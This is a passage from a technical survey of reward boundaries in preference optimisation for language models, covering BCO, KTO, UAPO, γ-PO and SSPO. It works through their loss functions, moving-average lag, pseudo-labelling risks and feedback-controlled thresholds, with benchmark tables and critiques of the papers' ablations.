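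The first part is the expression inside the logarithm of the DPO loss, and the error term is always positive. Lowering the classifier's loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, even though the classifier never has to compare two responses directly.

Moving $\delta$ doesn't change the DPO part, but it does change the error term. The product of $e^{-a}$ and $e^{-b}$ depends only on the reward gap, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. The best boundary therefore has $a=b$, which gives the midpoint:

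$$\delta=\frac{\hat r_w+\hat r_l}{2}$$

Unpaired feedback has no pairs from which to calculate midpoints, so BCO uses the midpoint between the average reward of all thumbs-up responses and the average reward of all thumbs-down responses. This still minimises the average error term if both sets of rewards are Gaussian with the same variance. If the variances are $s_w^2$ for thumbs-up responses and $s_l^2$ for thumbs-down responses, the best boundary is higher than the midpoint by $(s_l^2-s_w^2)/4$. For standard deviations of 1 and 2 respectively, the correction is 0.75. The midpoint also moves if the mix of prompts changes, even when the policy's rewards for individual responses stay the same.

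### What moving the boundary does to the updates

Suppose thumbs-up responses have an average implicit reward of −1 and thumbs-down responses an average of −3, so the midpoint is −2. The table shows how strongly each method pushes on a response at its label's average, assuming no gradient flows through the boundary and the two labels have equal weight.

| Boundary | BCO, thumbs-up | BCO, thumbs-down | KTO, thumbs-up | KTO, thumbs-down |
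|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| −2 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With the boundary at zero, the gradient of BCO's loss is about 15 times larger for the thumbs-up response than for the thumbs-down one, which the classifier already labels correctly with high confidence. Moving the boundary to −2 makes the two gradients equal in size and lowers the classifier's loss from 1.36 to 0.63, much closer to the DPO loss of 0.13. KTO's gradients would also be equal in size at −2, but its boundary can't reach that value because the estimate that sets it is clipped.

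The imbalance at zero has the advantage of counteracting falling rewards. When the boundary is at zero, raising both rewards by the same small amount lowers the loss, so training tends to bring them back up. A boundary that always moves with the rewards keeps the two labels in balance, but a common shift then doesn't change the loss, so both rewards can fall under BCO, as both rewards in a pair can under DPO.

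Jung and colleagues first tested the moving boundary on paired data, where the good and bad responses answer the same prompts. They trained StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B on two datasets. The moving boundary outperformed plain cross-entropy in all four combinations of model and dataset, and outperformed DPO in two of them.

A second experiment simulated real user feedback. It counted a stored response as a thumbs-up if its helpfulness score was 5 and as a thumbs-down otherwise. Good and bad responses then came from different mixes of prompts, with few thumbs-up for question answering. To correct for this, BCO gives more weight to thumbs-down responses whose prompts resemble those in the thumbs-up set. GPT-4 compared the trained StableLM with GPT-3.5 Turbo:

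| Training loss | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, boundary at zero | 12.18% |
| With moving boundary | 13.75% |
| With prompt correction | 14.84% |
| With both (BCO) | 16.16% |

The moving boundary added 1.6 points on its own and 1.3 points on top of the prompt correction. Jung and colleagues say that neither change alone gave a significant improvement. The experiment compares the moving boundary with one fixed at zero, but not with one fixed at a better value, such as the midpoint late in an earlier run. It's therefore unclear how much of the gain came from following the rewards and how much came from the boundary not being at zero.

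### How far a moving average lags behind

A midpoint calculated from one batch is noisy, so BCO smooths it with a moving average. The paper doesn't give the weights. With an exponential moving average, each new estimate is

$$\delta_t=(1-\alpha)\,\delta_{t-1}+\alpha\,m_t$$

where $m_t$ is the latest midpoint and $\alpha$ is its weight. Suppose the true midpoint moves by $d$ at every step, and ignore noise for now. Let $L_t=m_t-\delta_t$ be the distance by which the estimate lags. Substituting the formula for $\delta_t$ gives

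$$L_t=(1-\alpha)(m_t-\delta_{t-1})=(1-\alpha)(L_{t-1}+d)$$

The lag stops changing when $L_t=L_{t-1}$, and solving for it gives

$$L=\frac{d\,(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

The lag is $9d$ at $\alpha=0.1$ and $99d$ at $\alpha=0.01$. The estimate never catches up while the drift continues.

A smaller $\alpha$ averages out more noise. If the noise is independent across batches, with standard deviation $s$ in each, the estimate's noise has standard deviation $s\sqrt{\alpha/(2-\alpha)}$. In an example run, the midpoint falls steadily from 0 to −2 over 1,000 steps, so $d=-0.002$. Each batch has 32 thumbs-up and 32 thumbs-down responses, and the rewards in each group have a standard deviation of 2, so $s=0.25$.

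| $\alpha$ | Size of the lag | Remaining noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.144 |
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.057 |
| 0.05 | 0.038 | 0.040 |
| 0.01 | 0.198 | 0.018 |

In this example, values of $\alpha$ between 0.05 and 0.1 work best, but even a lag of 0.2 does little harm. With the boundary at −1.8 instead of −2, the push on the thumbs-up response is about 1.3 times the push on the thumbs-down one, compared with 15 times with the boundary at zero.

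With extreme smoothing ($\alpha=0.001$), the estimate would have reached only about −0.74 by the end of the run. Lag is also proportional to the speed of the drift, so an $\alpha$ that works on average could be too small during a sudden change, such as just after an increase in the learning rate.

### Using the batch mean

*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) adapts KTO to models that fill in a masked text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The exact probability of a response is too hard to compute for such models, so the method, ELBO-KTO, uses an estimated lower bound on its logarithm. It also replaces KTO's $z_0$ with the plain average of the log ratios in the current batch, which requires no mismatched pairs or extra forward pass. ELBO-KTO stops the gradient through this average but doesn't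 clip the average, so the boundary can fall below zero.

Unlike BCO's midpoint, a batch mean depends on how many responses of each label the batch contains. If good responses have an implicit reward of −1 and bad ones −3, a batch with four of each puts the boundary at −2. Seven good and one bad put it at −1.25, while one good and seven bad put it at −2.75. Jindal and colleagues trained with batches of eight, so such swings could be common. They prove that the batch mean minimises the noise from estimating log probabilities by random sampling, but not that it is the best place to separate good responses from bad ones.

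Their ablation is still the clearest evidence for a moving boundary among these methods. They trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, with and without the batch mean in three settings, and used a language model to judge the trained models' responses against those of the untrained model.

| $\beta$ | Learning rate | Win rate without a baseline | Win rate with the batch mean |
|---|---|---|---|
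| 0.2 | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| 0.1 | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 60.6% | 65.9% |
| 0.2 | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 57.4% | 64.7% |

The gains of 5.3 to 9.3 points are large compared with the 90% interval for the best run, which extends about 2 points either way. Using the batch mean also made the result less sensitive to the choice of settings. However, Jindal and colleagues compared the batch mean only with having no baseline, and not with KTO's clipped estimate, so it is unclear whether the batch mean helped because it can fall below zero. The results also may not carry over to ordinary language models.

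### A learned boundary for each prompt

KTO, BCO and ELBO-KTO all use one boundary for many prompts at a time, although different prompts can have very different reward levels. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, train the model to predict a boundary from the prompt. They call this boundary a utility anchor. A small linear function computes it from the model's output for the prompt, and their method, UAPO, uses it in the same loss as BCO, with the anchor $a(x)$ in place of $\delta$:

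$$-\log\sigma\big(r_w-a(x)\big)-\log\sigma\big(a(x)-r_l\big)$$

The rewards can come from DPO or SimPO, and the SimPO version is called SimUAPO. UAPO lets the gradient reach the anchor, so training moves it directly. The slope of the loss with respect to the anchor is

$$\sigma(a-r_w)-\sigma(r_l-a)$$

which is zero at $a=(r_w+r_l)/2$. For a single pair, gradient descent therefore leads to the same midpoint that BCO estimates by averaging. With rewards of −1 and −3 and an anchor at 0, the slope is 0.68, and the anchor moves down towards −2.

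UAPO can also use one good response with several bad ones. Its loss then adds up the exponentials of the bad rewards, which raises the anchor. If three bad responses each had a reward of −3 and the good response had a reward of −1, the anchor would be about −1.45.

Wang and colleagues plotted the anchor while training Gemma-2-9B with SimUAPO. The rewards of both good and bad responses fell, and the anchor stayed between them, so a learned boundary can follow falling rewards. They also give two prompts to show why each needs its own anchor:

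| Prompt | Good response | Anchor | Bad response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the numbers that aren't prime | −9.875 | −10.764 | −11.587 |
| Explain machine learning algorithms | −11.346 | −19.879 | −21.724 |

The first prompt's anchor would wrongly classify the second prompt's good response as bad, but a shared boundary at −11.45 would separate all four responses correctly. The second anchor is also far from the midpoint of its pair (about −16.5), so the learned boundary may not settle where the calculation for a single pair would put it.

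The benchmark results are mixed. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions.

| Model and test | DPO | UAPO | SimPO | SimUAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 20.5% | 23.1% | 29.0% | 28.6% |
| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | 13.4% | 11.1% | 19.9% | 17.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 41.2% | 41.2% | 50.1% | 51.2% |
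| Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | 33.9% | 32.1% | 27.7% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval 2 | 68.8% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 73.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Arena-Hard | 58.4% | 58.8% | 57.8% | 59.4% |

The anchor improved seven of the twelve results, left one unchanged and made four worse. It seemed to help more when each prompt had one good response and three bad ones. On AlpacaEval 2, this extra data raised Llama's score from 51.2% to 55.2% with SimUAPO but lowered it from 50.1% to 45.7% with SimPO.

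These comparisons change the loss and the boundary together. UAPO splits DPO's single pairwise comparison into two classifications and learns where to place the boundary. Isolating the effect of the learned boundary would require comparing UAPO with the same split loss using either a fixed anchor or BCO's running midpoint. The paper's main results include neither comparison.

### Margins that adapt to each pair

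With paired data, a method can put its boundary on the reward difference instead. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, replace SimPO's fixed margin with a separate margin $\gamma_i$ for each pair, in a method called γ-PO:

$$-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l-\gamma_i)$$

At each step, γ-PO calculates the current reward gap of every pair in the batch. It gives pairs with a large gap a higher margin and pairs with a small or negative gap a lower one. A penalty with coefficient $\tau$ keeps the margins from becoming too uneven. AlphaDPO and AMaPO also adapt the margin to each pair.

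Suppose the fixed margin is 1. A pair with a gap of 0 gets a push of 0.73, and a pair with a gap of 3 gets 0.12. If the method changes the margins to 0.5 for the first pair and 1.5 for the second, the pushes become 0.62 and 0.18. The weaker push on the ambiguous pair and the stronger push on the clear one help if the ambiguous pair has the wrong label, but are counterproductive if the label is right and the policy hasn't learned it yet.

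The adaptive margins in γ-PO address a different problem from the moving boundaries in BCO and UAPO. γ-PO adjusts its margins to the size of the reward gaps within pairs, which can grow during training until a fixed margin has little effect. If both rewards in a pair fall by the same amount, the gap and the margin don't change, so γ-PO doesn't correct the fall or need to track it.

Sun and colleagues compared the adaptive margin with SimPO's fixed one on four models. Averaged over two AlpacaEval 2 scores and Arena-Hard, the results were:

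| Model | SimPO | γ-SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.1% | 47.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 26.9% | 29.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 63.6% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.2% | 46.0% |

This comparison nearly isolates the effect of adapting the margin, since SimPO already has one. But γ-PO has an extra setting, $\tau$, which Sun and colleagues found strongly affects the results, so some of the gain may come from additional tuning. The Mistral result also calls for caution because its plotted margins all lie between about 0.23 and 0.28, and a change of 0.05 in the margin can change the push on a pair by at most 0.0125. Such small adjustments seem unlikely to have raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rates by about 2 points, and each win rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

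The adaptive margin's advantage over the fixed one was smaller when some labels were deliberately wrong, although it might be expected to help most there. When Sun and colleagues reversed 10% of the training pairs for Mistral-7B, the average score was 26.3% with the adaptive margin and 24.9% with the fixed one. With 20% reversed, the scores were 24.7% and 23.1%, and a version of SimPO with a different correction for noisy labels was only 0.3 points behind the adaptive margin.

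### Comparing the methods with each other

Of these methods, only KTO appears in several of the comparisons, and its results vary with the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues found in 2024 that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In the 2025 experiments by Sun and colleagues, KTO's average was 2 to 9 points lower than DPO's on all four models. Wang and colleagues report that on AlpacaEval 2, KTO beat their DPO run with Mistral-7B but trailed it by about 7 points with Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

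The difference may come from the kind of feedback. Sun and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt, scored them with one reward model and paired the best with the worst, which should give fairly consistent labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues had predicted that DPO would do better when preferences contain little noise and few contradictions. Jung and colleagues simulated user feedback in which the good and bad labels came from different mixes of prompts. With this feedback, KTO did not improve StableLM on two of three datasets, while BCO improved it on all three.

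Neither of the 2025 comparisons with KTO includes BCO, and both test KTO on data that started as pairs, so they can't show whether a learned anchor is better than a running midpoint for separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels.

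## How can a boundary be tracked when most responses are unlabelled?

KTO, BCO and UAPO train only on responses that people have judged. SSPO also gives pseudo-labels to unpaired responses, so a misplaced threshold can make training raise the probability of a bad response or lower that of a good one. Pseudo-labelling could still save a lot of money, since Lee and colleagues put the cost of one human comparison at $10 to $30.

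### One training step

SSPO uses SimPO's reward, with $\beta=10$ and a margin of 2. At every step it scores a batch of labelled pairs and unpaired answers with the current policy. It then normalises the rewards by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation, so a shift common to all rewards has little effect on the labels.

The next task is to estimate how the rewards of the labelled winners and losers are distributed. SSPO does this by kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on each observed reward and averages the curves. For $n$ winners with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_n$, the estimated density is

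$$\hat f_w(r)=\frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\!\left(\frac{r-r_i}{h}\right),\qquad K(u)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-u^2/2}$$

The bandwidth $h$ is the width of each small curve. If it is too narrow, the estimate is a row of spikes, and if it is too wide, the winners and losers become hard to tell apart. The losers' density $\hat f_l$ is estimated in the same way.

SSPO then searches for the threshold with the lowest Bayes risk, which is the expected share of responses on the wrong side:

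$$R(\delta)=p\int_{-\infty}^{\delta}\hat f_w(r)\,dr+(1-p)\int_{\delta}^{\infty}\hat f_l(r)\,dr$$

Here $p$ is the assumed share of good responses among the unpaired ones. Suppose the densities are bell curves with standard deviation 1 and means of 1 and −1. At $p=0.5$ the best threshold is 0, which mislabels 16% of responses. At $p=0.8$ the best threshold falls to −0.69, because there are now more good responses to misclassify.

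With equal spreads and $p=0.5$, this is the midpoint that BCO uses. If the losers' standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, the best threshold is −0.24, which mislabels 23.0% of responses, compared with 23.4% at the midpoint. Estimating whole densities therefore gains little unless the rewards have an unusual distribution, such as two clusters of winners.

SSPO smooths the result with an exponential moving average, where $\delta_B$ is the threshold estimated from the latest batch:

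$$\delta_t=0.95\,\delta_{t-1}+0.05\,\delta_B$$

SSPO updates the running mean and standard deviation with the same weights. When the drift is steady, an average like this lags by 19 steps' worth of movement, which is tolerable in runs of several hundred steps. Finally, SSPO labels each unpaired answer good if its normalised reward is above $\delta_t$ and bad otherwise.

SSPO's printed pseudocode estimates the densities from raw rewards but compares the resulting threshold with normalised rewards. Implemented as written, it would compare a threshold of perhaps −8 with rewards that average about 0, and so label nearly every unpaired answer good. Lee and colleagues write that they standardise the rewards, so the mismatch is probably a notation error.

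### How hard SSPO pushes on its own labels

To train on an unpaired answer, SSPO compares it with an imaginary opponent whose reward is exactly at the threshold. The loss is

$$\begin{cases}-p\,\log\sigma(r-\delta_t) & \text{if SSPO labels the answer good}\\ -(1-p)\,\log\sigma(\delta_t-r) & \text{if SSPO labels it bad}\end{cases}$$

SSPO pushes hardest on the responses nearest the threshold, whose labels are the least certain. At $p=0.5$, the push is 0.25 at the threshold, 0.06 at a distance of 2 and 0.003 at a distance of 5. Lee and colleagues describe the push as strong for responses far above the threshold, but under their gradient formula it is weak there.

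BCO's loss looks similar, but when a person has labelled a response good and its reward is far below BCO's boundary, training pushes the reward back up strongly. This can't happen to an unpaired response in SSPO, because the pseudo-label depends on which side of the boundary the response's reward is already on. Training on that label can only push the reward further to the same side.

SSPO limits the damage by giving the labelled pairs most of the weight at first. The total loss is $\omega_t$ times the loss on the pairs plus $1-\omega_t$ times the loss on the unpaired answers, with

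$$\omega_t=\max\left(\frac{n_L}{n_L+n_U},\;e^{-\lambda t}\right)$$

where $n_L$ is the number of labelled pairs and $n_U$ the number of unpaired answers. With $\lambda=0.001$, the weight on the pairs halves every 693 steps, and with $\lambda=0.005$ every 139 steps. With 611 pairs and 20,786 unpaired answers, it can fall as low as 2.9%.

### A gap of nine standard deviations

The main theorem gives a condition under which one threshold separates every labelled winner from every labelled loser. Let the mean rewards be $\mu_w$ and $\mu_l$, and suppose the tails of the two distributions fall at least as fast as those of bell curves with standard deviations $s_w$ and $s_l$. If non-negative numbers $t_1$ and $t_2$ satisfy

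$$n_L\left(e^{-t_1^2/2s_l^2}+e^{-t_2^2/2s_w^2}\right)\le\alpha,\qquad \delta^*=\mu_l+t_1=\mu_w-t_2$$

then $\delta^*$ separates the two groups with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The proof bounds the chance that any one response falls on the wrong side and adds up these chances for all the winners and losers.

The two expressions for $\delta^*$ can both hold only if the means are $t_1+t_2$ apart. Take 611 pairs, $s_w=s_l=1$ and $\alpha=0.05$. The smallest total comes from making $t_1$ and $t_2$ equal, which gives

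$$t=\sqrt{2\ln\frac{2\times 611}{0.05}}\approx 4.5$$

The means must therefore be about 9 standard deviations apart. With 6,113 pairs, this rises to about 10, because each extra pair is another chance for a winner to score below a loser.

Lee and colleagues plot the reward densities while training Mistral on 1,255 business comparisons. For that many pairs, the theorem requires a gap of 9.3 standard deviations. With a gap that large, a threshold halfway between two bell curves would mislabel about two responses in a million. The plotted densities overlap substantially at step 100, as the researchers point out, and become distinct only later. In their ICLR 2026 slides, they illustrate the theorem with rewards from toy data instead and call the Bayes-risk threshold "One Option".

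SSPO doesn't need perfect separation, and a threshold that mislabels 16% of answers might well be good enough, but the theorem gives no guarantee in that case. The theorem also covers rewards only at a single moment, so it doesn't establish that a moving average will follow the best threshold as the policy changes. Lee and colleagues argue, but don't prove, that the average tracks the optimum after many updates, provided the optimum moves slowly and the batch estimates are right on average.

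### Two labelled pairs per batch

The batch estimates could be poor when labels are scarce. The reported running times imply that one epoch with 611 pairs processes about 21,300 examples, or roughly one pass over the pairs and the unpaired answers together. If the training code mixes them at random, a batch of 64 contains fewer than two labelled pairs on average, and about 16% of batches contain none. With 6,113 pairs, the average is between 14 and 15.

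A density built from one or two rewards can give a strange threshold. Suppose a batch contains a single pair and the winner scores below the loser. At $p=0.5$, every threshold has a Bayes risk above one half, and the risk gets closer to one half as the threshold moves away from both rewards. The search over 200 values therefore returns one end of its range. The moving average gives this value a weight of only 0.05, but its influence takes 14 steps to halve.

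If errors in different batches are independent, the moving average has only 16% as much noise as a single estimate. But averaging doesn't remove a consistent error, so if small batches tend to put the threshold too high, the average will also be too high. Pooling the labelled rewards from many recent batches before estimating the densities would probably be safer, although the older rewards would be slightly out of date.

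### Most of the gain comes from the extra data

Lee and colleagues used 1% or 10% of UltraFeedback (611 or 6,113 pairs) as labelled data and added 20,786 answers from UltraChat, a set of single conversations. They compared SSPO with ordinary preference methods such as KTO and with two methods that generate their own labels. SSRM labels unlabelled pairs when the model is confident enough, and SPA generates new response pairs and ranks them by DPO's implicit reward. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

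| Method | Mistral, 611 pairs | Mistral, 6,113 pairs | Llama 3, 611 pairs | Llama 3, 6,113 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.0% | 18.0% | 12.1% | 13.0% |
| SimPO | 13.2% | 18.1% | 14.3% | 13.0% |
| KTO | 16.4% | 18.8% | 14.4% | 16.7% |
| SSRM | 14.9% | 16.2% | 14.9% | 15.1% |
| SPA | 18.2% | 19.1% | 13.4% | 14.5% |
| SSPO | 26.7% | 30.0% | 14.8% | 20.7% |

With Mistral and 611 pairs, SSPO beat the best of the other methods by 8.5 points, and it also beat all of them when they had ten times as many pairs. Llama 3 with 611 pairs is the exception, where SSRM was 0.1 points ahead of SSPO. The ablation table gives SSPO 15.0% for what appears to be the same run. With Llama 3 and 6,113 pairs, both KTO and SSRM scored higher than SSPO did with 611, which contradicts the abstract's claim that Llama 3 trained with SSPO on 1% of the data consistently surpasses strong baselines trained on 10%.

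SSPO's large lead over DPO with Mistral partly reflects much more training. DPO made one pass over 611 pairs in batches of 64, about ten updates, at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. SSPO made two passes over the pairs and the unpaired answers, roughly 670 updates, at a learning rate 20 times higher.

An appendix reports a much fairer comparison. Lee and colleagues gave DPO and SimPO the same unpaired answers and trained the model to imitate all of them, as if every one were good.

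| Method, trained on Mistral | 611 pairs | 6,113 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, imitating all unpaired answers | 26.5% | 29.5% |
| SimPO, imitating all unpaired answers | 25.1% | 27.3% |
| SSPO | 26.7% | 30.0% |

DPO rose from 17.0% to 26.5% without a threshold, and SSPO's threshold added at most another 0.2 points. With 6,113 pairs, the difference was 0.5 points. SSPO's lead over SimPO was larger, at 1.6 and 2.7 points, and SimPO is the more similar method because SSPO uses SimPO's reward. The uncorrected win rates favour SSPO over DPO by slightly more than a point. On this evidence, the unpaired answers were valuable, but sorting them into good and bad added little.

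One of the paper's examples fits this reading. Asked how to sew on a button, the model trained with KTO replied in two sentences, while the SSPO model gave numbered instructions. The UltraChat pool contained similar instructions, which SSPO had labelled good. The KTO run did not use the UltraChat answers in its preference training. A model trained to imitate all of them alongside the pairs would also have learned from those instructions.

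### What the ablations change

The paper contains no comparison with a frozen threshold, which could be estimated once, after perhaps 100 steps, and kept for the rest of the run. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the experiments whether following the drift helped. Normalisation complicates the test, because a threshold frozen on the normalised scale still moves on the original one. A full test would also have to freeze the running mean and standard deviation.

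The scheduler ablation replaces the falling weight on labelled pairs with a constant one. On Mistral with 611 pairs, a constant weight of 0.5 lowered the win rate from 26.7% to 26.0%. With 6,113 pairs, the win rate fell from 30.0% to 29.3% at a weight of 0.5 and to 27.5% at 0.1. The schedule seems to matter only modestly, and the threshold kept moving in all these runs.

Changing the assumed share of good responses comes closer to a test of where the threshold should be:

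| Assumed share $p$ | Mistral, 6,113 pairs | Llama 3, 6,113 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.6% | 17.8% |
| 0.3 | 29.0% | 19.9% |
| 0.5 | 30.0% | 20.7% |
| 0.7 | 28.8% | 20.7% |
| 0.9 | 25.7% | 19.5% |

In the bell-curve example, raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.9 would move the threshold from 1.10 to −1.10, slightly more than the distance between the two means. But $p$ also sets the weights in the loss. At $p=0.1$, an answer labelled bad counts nine times as much as one labelled good at the same distance from the threshold, so it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from the labels. Lee and colleagues call SSPO robust because even the worst settings beat the main baselines. But ordinary baselines such as DPO and KTO did not use the UltraChat answers in preference training, and DPO with imitation (29.5%) beat every setting except 0.5.

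### A toy result that looks too good

Lee and colleagues also tested SSPO on an artificial task with a known answer. Each prompt was ten random words, and the shortest word should be preferred to the longest. They trained GPT-2-small, an old and very small language model, on 10, 50 or 100 labelled pairs and 1,000 unpaired samples. With 10 pairs, SSPO chose correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 76.2% for SimPO. With 100 pairs, SSPO reached 96.0%, compared with 84.6% for DPO.

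They then swapped the winner and loser in half of the labelled pairs. These labels carry no information about whether short or long words should win, so accuracy should average 50%. SSPO scored 75.7% with 10 pairs, 65.6% with 50 and 56.3% with 100. The researchers present this as robustness to noise, but no method can learn from these labels which words should win.

The information must have come from somewhere else, or the result was luck. DPO, SimPO and a third baseline, ORPO, also scored above 50% at all three sizes, by 3 to 9 points, which suggests that short words had a small advantage regardless of the training labels. GPT-2 may have assigned higher probability to short, common words from the start, and SSPO's pseudo-labels could then have amplified a bias that happened to be correct. Selecting checkpoints by validation loss could also have helped if the validation labels were clean.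 Luck probably played some part, since with 10 pairs SSPO did better with half the labels swapped than with 30% swapped (69.8%).

### Confirmation bias

If SSPO did amplify a starting bias in the toy task, it could just as easily amplify a wrong one. Suppose the policy initially gives terse but correct answers rewards slightly below the threshold. SSPO labels them bad, and training makes them less likely. Because the network shares features between responses, terse answers preferred in the labelled pairs may lose reward too. SSPO then estimates its next threshold from rewards that its own mistakes have changed. Researchers call this confirmation bias, a common problem when a model trains on its own labels.

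Training pushes the reward of every unpaired answer away from the threshold, so the rewards tend to split into two clear groups even if they initially had nothing to do with quality. A clean split in the rewards late in training is therefore weak evidence that the pseudo-labels are right.

SSPO's one real safeguard is that it estimates the densities from labelled pairs only. A wrong pseudo-label can still affect the threshold by changing the policy, but it can't enter the estimate as a false winner or loser. Lee and colleagues add that the labelled pairs dominate the early updates, when the densities still overlap, and that models tend to learn clean patterns before they fit noise. They also argue that if pseudo-labels are nearly random, their upward and downward pushes partly cancel.

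These arguments are stronger for random errors than for systematic ones. If SSPO mislabels terse answers as a group, the errors all push those answers in the same direction and don't cancel out. The schedule also shifts weight away from the labelled pairs as training goes on, so the pairs have the least influence late in training, when mistakes have had time to build up. A developer could measure the problem by hiding the labels of a few hundred known responses, mixing them in with the unpaired ones, and checking at intervals how many of their pseudo-labels are right.

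Leaving doubtful answers unlabelled would also help. SSRM accepts a pseudo-label only if its confidence is at least 0.8, while SSPO labels everything. In the bell-curve example, a 0.8 cutoff would exclude answers within 0.69 of the threshold, which is a third of them, and cut the share of wrong labels from 16% to 7%.

SSRM also has an easier task because it labels pairs, so it needs no threshold on a single score. The same is true of Semi-DPO, a method for image generators from *Learning from Noisy Preferences* (Liu, 2026). Semi-DPO treats pairs with conflicting preference signals as unlabelled.

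### When the unlabelled answers come from somewhere else

SSPO learns its threshold on labelled pairs of responses and applies it to single, unlabelled responses from a different dataset. In the main experiments, the pairs came from UltraFeedback and the single responses from UltraChat. In the business experiments, the pairs came from a business preference dataset and the single responses from one based on business books. A threshold that sorts the pairs well could therefore sort the single responses badly, even if it keeps up with reward drift.

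SSPO is likely to mislabel some kinds of text because SimPO's reward is an average log probability, which depends on how predictable a text is. Suppose labelled winners average −7 and losers −9, with the threshold at −8. Routine code might average −4 and poetry −12. SSPO would then label almost all the code good and almost all the poetry bad, whatever their quality. Subtracting one running mean from all the rewards wouldn't change this, since the gap between code and poetry would remain.

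Earlier training can cause a similar error. Lee and colleagues started from models already fine-tuned on UltraChat. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the answers in its training data, so the UltraChat answers may have begun with higher rewards than equally good answers from UltraFeedback. SSPO would then tend to label too many UltraChat answers as good.

The share of good answers can differ too. The labelled data contains exactly one winner for every loser, but a collection of expert answers might be 95% good. Lee and colleagues set $p$ to 0.5 because they had no preference information about UltraChat. In the bell-curve example, with 95% good answers:

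| Rule | Threshold | Wrong labels | Good answers among those labelled bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p=0.5$ | 0 | 16% | 78% |
| $p=0.95$ | −1.47 | 4% | 29% |
| Label everything good | none | 5% | none labelled bad |

With $p=0.5$, most of the answers that SSPO makes less likely would be good, and labelling every answer good would produce less than a third as many mistakes as SSPO's threshold. Even with the correct $p$, the threshold would be barely more accurate than labelling every answer good. This may be why imitating every UltraChat answer worked almost as well as SSPO, although nobody has measured what share of those answers is good.

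A developer would do better to have people judge a few hundred of the unpaired answers than to collect more comparisons from the original source, which wouldn't fix any of these errors. The judgements would give an estimate of $p$ and a direct check on where the threshold belongs. If the answers cover very different kinds of prompt, each kind may need its own sample.

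## Can a controller hold the share of accepted responses steady?

SSPO places its threshold by comparing labelled good and bad responses. A developer without labels can instead choose what share of responses to accept, and keep moving the threshold so that this share stays the same. This is feedback control, which thermostats also use to hold a room's temperature. At each step, the developer measures the pass rate, compares it with the target, and moves the threshold in proportion to the difference:

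$$T_{k+1}=T_k+g\,(P_k-P^*)$$

Here $T_k$ is the threshold at step $k$, $P_k$ is the pass rate, $P^*$ is the target, $g$ is the gain and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. If 40% of responses pass when the target is 30%, a gain of $0.5\sigma$ raises the threshold by $0.05\sigma$. GRPO's group mean follows the scores without a controller, but a developer can't set it to accept 30% of responses. Lagrange multipliers use the same kind of feedback to adjust the weight of a penalty.

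### The error that drift leaves behind

If the policy's scores rise by $d$ at every step, the threshold must also rise by $d$ at every step to keep up. But the threshold moves only when the pass rate is off target. The pass rate therefore settles where the correction equals the drift:

$$g\,(P-P^*)=d\quad\Rightarrow\quad P-P^*=\frac{d}{g}$$

With a drift of $0.02\sigma$ per step and a gain of $0.5\sigma$, the error is 0.04, so the pass rate is 34% when the target is 30%. This error lasts as long as the drift does, like the lag of a moving average.

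A developer who knows the drift is steady could aim for 26% and get 30%. A more general remedy is to add a second term, which accumulates past errors, to each move. Under steady drift, this term grows until it equals $d$, and the error disappears. But when the drift stops, the accumulated term keeps pushing the threshold for a while, so the pass rate overshoots.

Raising the gain also shrinks the error, but too high a gain causes oscillation. Near the target, raising the threshold by a small amount $\delta$ lowers the pass rate by $f\delta$, where $f$ is the density of scores at the threshold. Without drift, the error $e_k=P_k-P^*$ then follows

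$$e_{k+1}\approx(1-gf)\,e_k$$

For bell-curve scores and a 30% target, $f$ is about $0.35/\sigma$. At a gain of $0.5\sigma$, each step removes about 17% of the remaining error. Above $2.9\sigma$, each correction overshoots, so the pass rate alternates between too high and too low. Above $5.8\sigma$, each overshoot is larger than the last, so the pass rate never settles.

Measurement noise is another reason to keep the gain low. In a batch of 64 responses, the measured pass rate varies by about 6 percentage points even when the threshold is exactly right, and a high gain turns this noise into large changes in the threshold. The table uses the same drift and target as before.

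| Gain | Average pass rate under drift | Random variation in the true pass rate | Response to an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1\sigma$ | 50% | about 1 point | Corrects it slowly |
| $0.5\sigma$ | 34% | about 2 points | Corrects it steadily |
| $2\sigma$ | 31% | about 4 points | Corrects it quickly |
| $5\sigma$ | 30.4% | about 15 points | Overshoots, then settles |
| $7\sigma$ | none | none | Never settles |

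A developer who has the whole batch could sort the scores and keep the top 30% without a controller. A controller is more useful when the developer must decide on each response before seeing the rest of the batch.

### Filtering half-finished images

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) face that situation in *Uni-Synergy*. Their method, Sync-R1, trains a 1.3-billion-parameter model to answer questions about a particular person, pet or object and to generate images of it. The model refines each image over many steps. Sync-R1 scores the image about a fifth of the way through and abandons it if the score is below a threshold. It keeps starting new images until nine have passed, then completes those nine and uses them for a GRPO-style update.

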